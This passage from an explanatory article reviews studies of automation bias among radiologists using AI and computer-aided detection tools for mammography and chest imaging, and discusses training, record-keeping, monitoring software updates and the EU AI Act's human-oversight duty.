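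Unlike the mild warning, the strong warning had a measurable effect, and it did not make participants miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers. But even participants told to ignore the marks made more errors when the marks were wrong.

The comparison probably overstates what a warning can do. In the second and third experiments, the "benefits" group was told that CAD greatly helps people find cancers and was asked to use it. No group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference may exist because this encouragement made the "benefits" group trust CAD too much. A hospital that buys an aid is also unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it.

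The strong warning mainly stopped people from believing false marks. In the third experiment, only 60 of the 305 marked images had the mark on a cancer, so a warning that the marks were often wrong was accurate. The warning did not significantly reduce misses of unmarked cancers in either experiment, although these are the cases in which an aid can falsely reassure a reader. The fall in misses in the second experiment was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it did not recur when cancer was rarer, as it is in screening.

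In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to influence radiologists’ attitudes. Ninety-two radiologists, about two-thirds in Iran and the rest in Europe, gave a BI-RADS grade to each breast in 15 mammographic examinations. They could click to see a suggested grade that they believed came from a real AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

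The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into seven groups, four to test the effect of attitudes toward AI and three to test the effect of explanations. Of the first four groups, one watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, one watched a video about its weaknesses, one watched a video about both, and one watched no video. Of the other three, one saw only the suggestions, one could also open a heatmap, and one could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the lesion's shape.

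Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected the radiologists' errors. Overall, 78% of their grades were correct when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. With an average of 13 radiologists per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was also a weak test of the bar chart, because radiologists opened it for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where it was available.

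The videos were about medical AI in general. A radiologist who has learned that AI sometimes fails still does not know which suggestions to reject. In this experiment the suggestions were right 73% of the time and the radiologists 64%. When a radiologist's grade differed from the suggestion, the radiologist was wrong in 70% of cases. A video that made radiologists reject more suggestions, without helping them choose which ones, would probably have lowered their accuracy.

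### Examples, feedback and unaided practice

Examples of an aid's errors could help readers make that choice. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave 20 readers, most of them radiologists, from seven Dutch hospitals a tutorial on an AI that finds nodules on chest CT and estimates whether they are cancer. The tutorial used three scans to show an obvious cancer, false marks and missed nodules. Half of the readers also answered four questions about the AI's abilities and received feedback.

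The tutorial raised the readers' average score on a questionnaire about what the AI could and could not do from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. The readers then assessed seven scans, first without the AI's output and then with it. They changed their advice on follow-up in 12 of 140 assessments, going from wrong to right in seven and from right to wrong in one.

The questions with feedback made no significant difference to the readers' knowledge or to how often they used the AI's advice. Because everyone took some form of the tutorial, the experiment cannot show whether learning about the errors changed how they read. Using the AI on seven scans did not improve their knowledge further. However, readers who also saw a list of each nodule's features came to trust the AI less, and some had noticed that it gave different estimates for nodules that looked alike.

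General familiarisation does not seem to be enough. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists saw 50 example images before they began but still treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading.

*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* tested feedback on readers' own performance. Six readers judged four sets of radiographs with and without CAD and received individual feedback after each set. They did not become significantly better at using CAD or at telling its correct marks from its false ones. A few sessions with six readers cannot rule out that months of feedback would help, or that feedback would work better with a more accurate aid.

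The argument for practising without computer aids is that skills fade without use. Singh and colleagues recommend such practice for trainees but did not test it. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, Rezazade Mehrizi similarly argues that routine tasks exercise attention, and that removing all of them would also remove the pauses in which attention recovers.

### Residents who changed only their confidence

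*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* did not test training, but its results suggest what training should cover. Ten residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, graded 112 examinations, which gave 2,230 readings of single breasts. Four weeks later, they saw the AI's output beside their earlier grades and could revise the grades and their confidence in them.

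They changed the grade in 216 readings (9.7%), usually in the direction of the AI's output.

| AI output | Readings | Grade raised | Grade lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

Of these changes, 131 moved the grade closer to the one two experts had agreed on and 80 moved it further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The clearest gain was on breasts the experts had placed in category 4 or 5. Residents put 72% of these in category 4 or 5 before they saw the output and 82% afterwards.

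In another 325 readings (14.6%), the residents kept their grade but changed their confidence. They attributed 271 of these changes to trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and 18 to something the AI had pointed out. Across all readings, confidence rose in 372 and fell in 57.

Some extra confidence was reasonable when the AI agreed with the residents, but much of that agreement repeated evidence they already had. The AI had analysed only the ordinary mammograms, which the residents had already read along with tomosynthesis images. The residents' grades also matched the experts' in fewer than half of all readings, so the residents probably became surer of many grades that the experts would have changed, though usually by only one category.

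Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but the study cannot establish the cause, because the residents never did a second reading without AI and people may become more confident just from seeing a case again with their earlier answer beside it. Still, a teacher who reviewed only the changed grades would miss the more common change, which was a rise in confidence.

### What a department could record

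Current proposals go further than the evidence. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, lists nine skills he would teach residents, including reading the image before opening the AI's output, noticing when they have started to read faster, and writing one line whenever they overrule the AI or defer to it. He expects a year of these notes to show where the tool fails in a particular department. The list is his opinion, and he does not report a trial of it.

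Disagreements between the reader and the aid would be easy to log, but the log would miss every case in which both make the same mistake. Rezazade Mehrizi says the most dangerous situation is when both "look at the same thing, and drift together". A department can find these cases only by following patients until a cancer appears or enough time has passed to make one unlikely.

Individual radiologists also see too few of the aid's failures to learn a pattern. In the earlier screening example, the aid misses six cancers among 10,000 women, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about three of them a year. A department could pool these cases over several years and use them for teaching.

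| Item | What it would help the department find out |
|---|---|
| Reader's grade and confidence before seeing the output | Whether the output changed a judgement or only made the reader surer of it |
| The aid's marks, score and threshold | What the reader saw |
| Reader's final grade and confidence | Whether the reader moved towards the output |
| Software versions of the aid and the mammography machine | Whether a run of errors began with an update |
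| Biopsy results and cancers diagnosed later | Who was right, including when both were wrong |

Keeping such a record might affect how radiologists read images. Dratsch told RSNA that readers who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. But the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay on file, so a log that readers fear could make them defer to the aid.

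Radiologists early in their training may need the most attention, since wrong computer output often influences them more. According to AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser's editorial on Taib and colleagues' experiment calls for particular care in preparing residents.

### Noticing a change after a software update

Training readers to know an aid's weaknesses works only while those weaknesses stay the same. Clauser warns, in remarks quoted by Hall, that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good aid may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its aid on a separate set of cases representative of its patients.

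Five radiology societies gave similar advice in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They recommend checking an aid's accuracy on the local population before introducing it and monitoring it for drift afterwards. The aid's settings may also need local adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British project that deployed an AI at 12 screening sites and chose its threshold in repeated steps.

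Suppose a department tests an update to its computer aid on stored mammograms from 200 women with cancer and 1,000 without, having kept the old version's output for each. The old version flagged 180 of the cancers and the new one flags 170. If these results came from two different sets of women, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.13). But both versions were run on the same images, so the department can look at the cancers on which they disagree. The new version misses 14 that the old one flagged and flags four that the old one missed. A split that uneven would be unusual if the versions were equally good (p = 0.03), and radiologists can look at the 14 to see what they have in common.

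The department would make the same comparison for the 1,000 women without cancer. If false marks had also fallen, the update might only have raised the threshold, and resetting it might be enough.

Stored mammograms cannot reveal a problem caused by a new mammography machine, because the old machine produced them. To detect such a problem, the department could track how often the aid flags current examinations. If the aid normally flags 100 of the 1,000 examinations in a month, the count will usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a month with 140 flags would be a reason to investigate. The count would not show whether the aid had become better or worse, but it would be available within weeks, while missed cancers can take years to appear.

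These checks measure only the aid. To learn whether readers have come to trust it too much, the department would need a record of their answers before and after they saw its output.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act generally classes a computer aid as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act's article on human oversight requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

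That article does not require a particular course or proof that readers can resist wrong output. A provider could try to meet the duty with a written warning, although the mild warning in the first Warwick experiment had no measurable effect on errors.

The duty does not yet apply to these aids. An amendment postponing the rules for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to CMS, another law firm. The original deadline was a year earlier, according to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.
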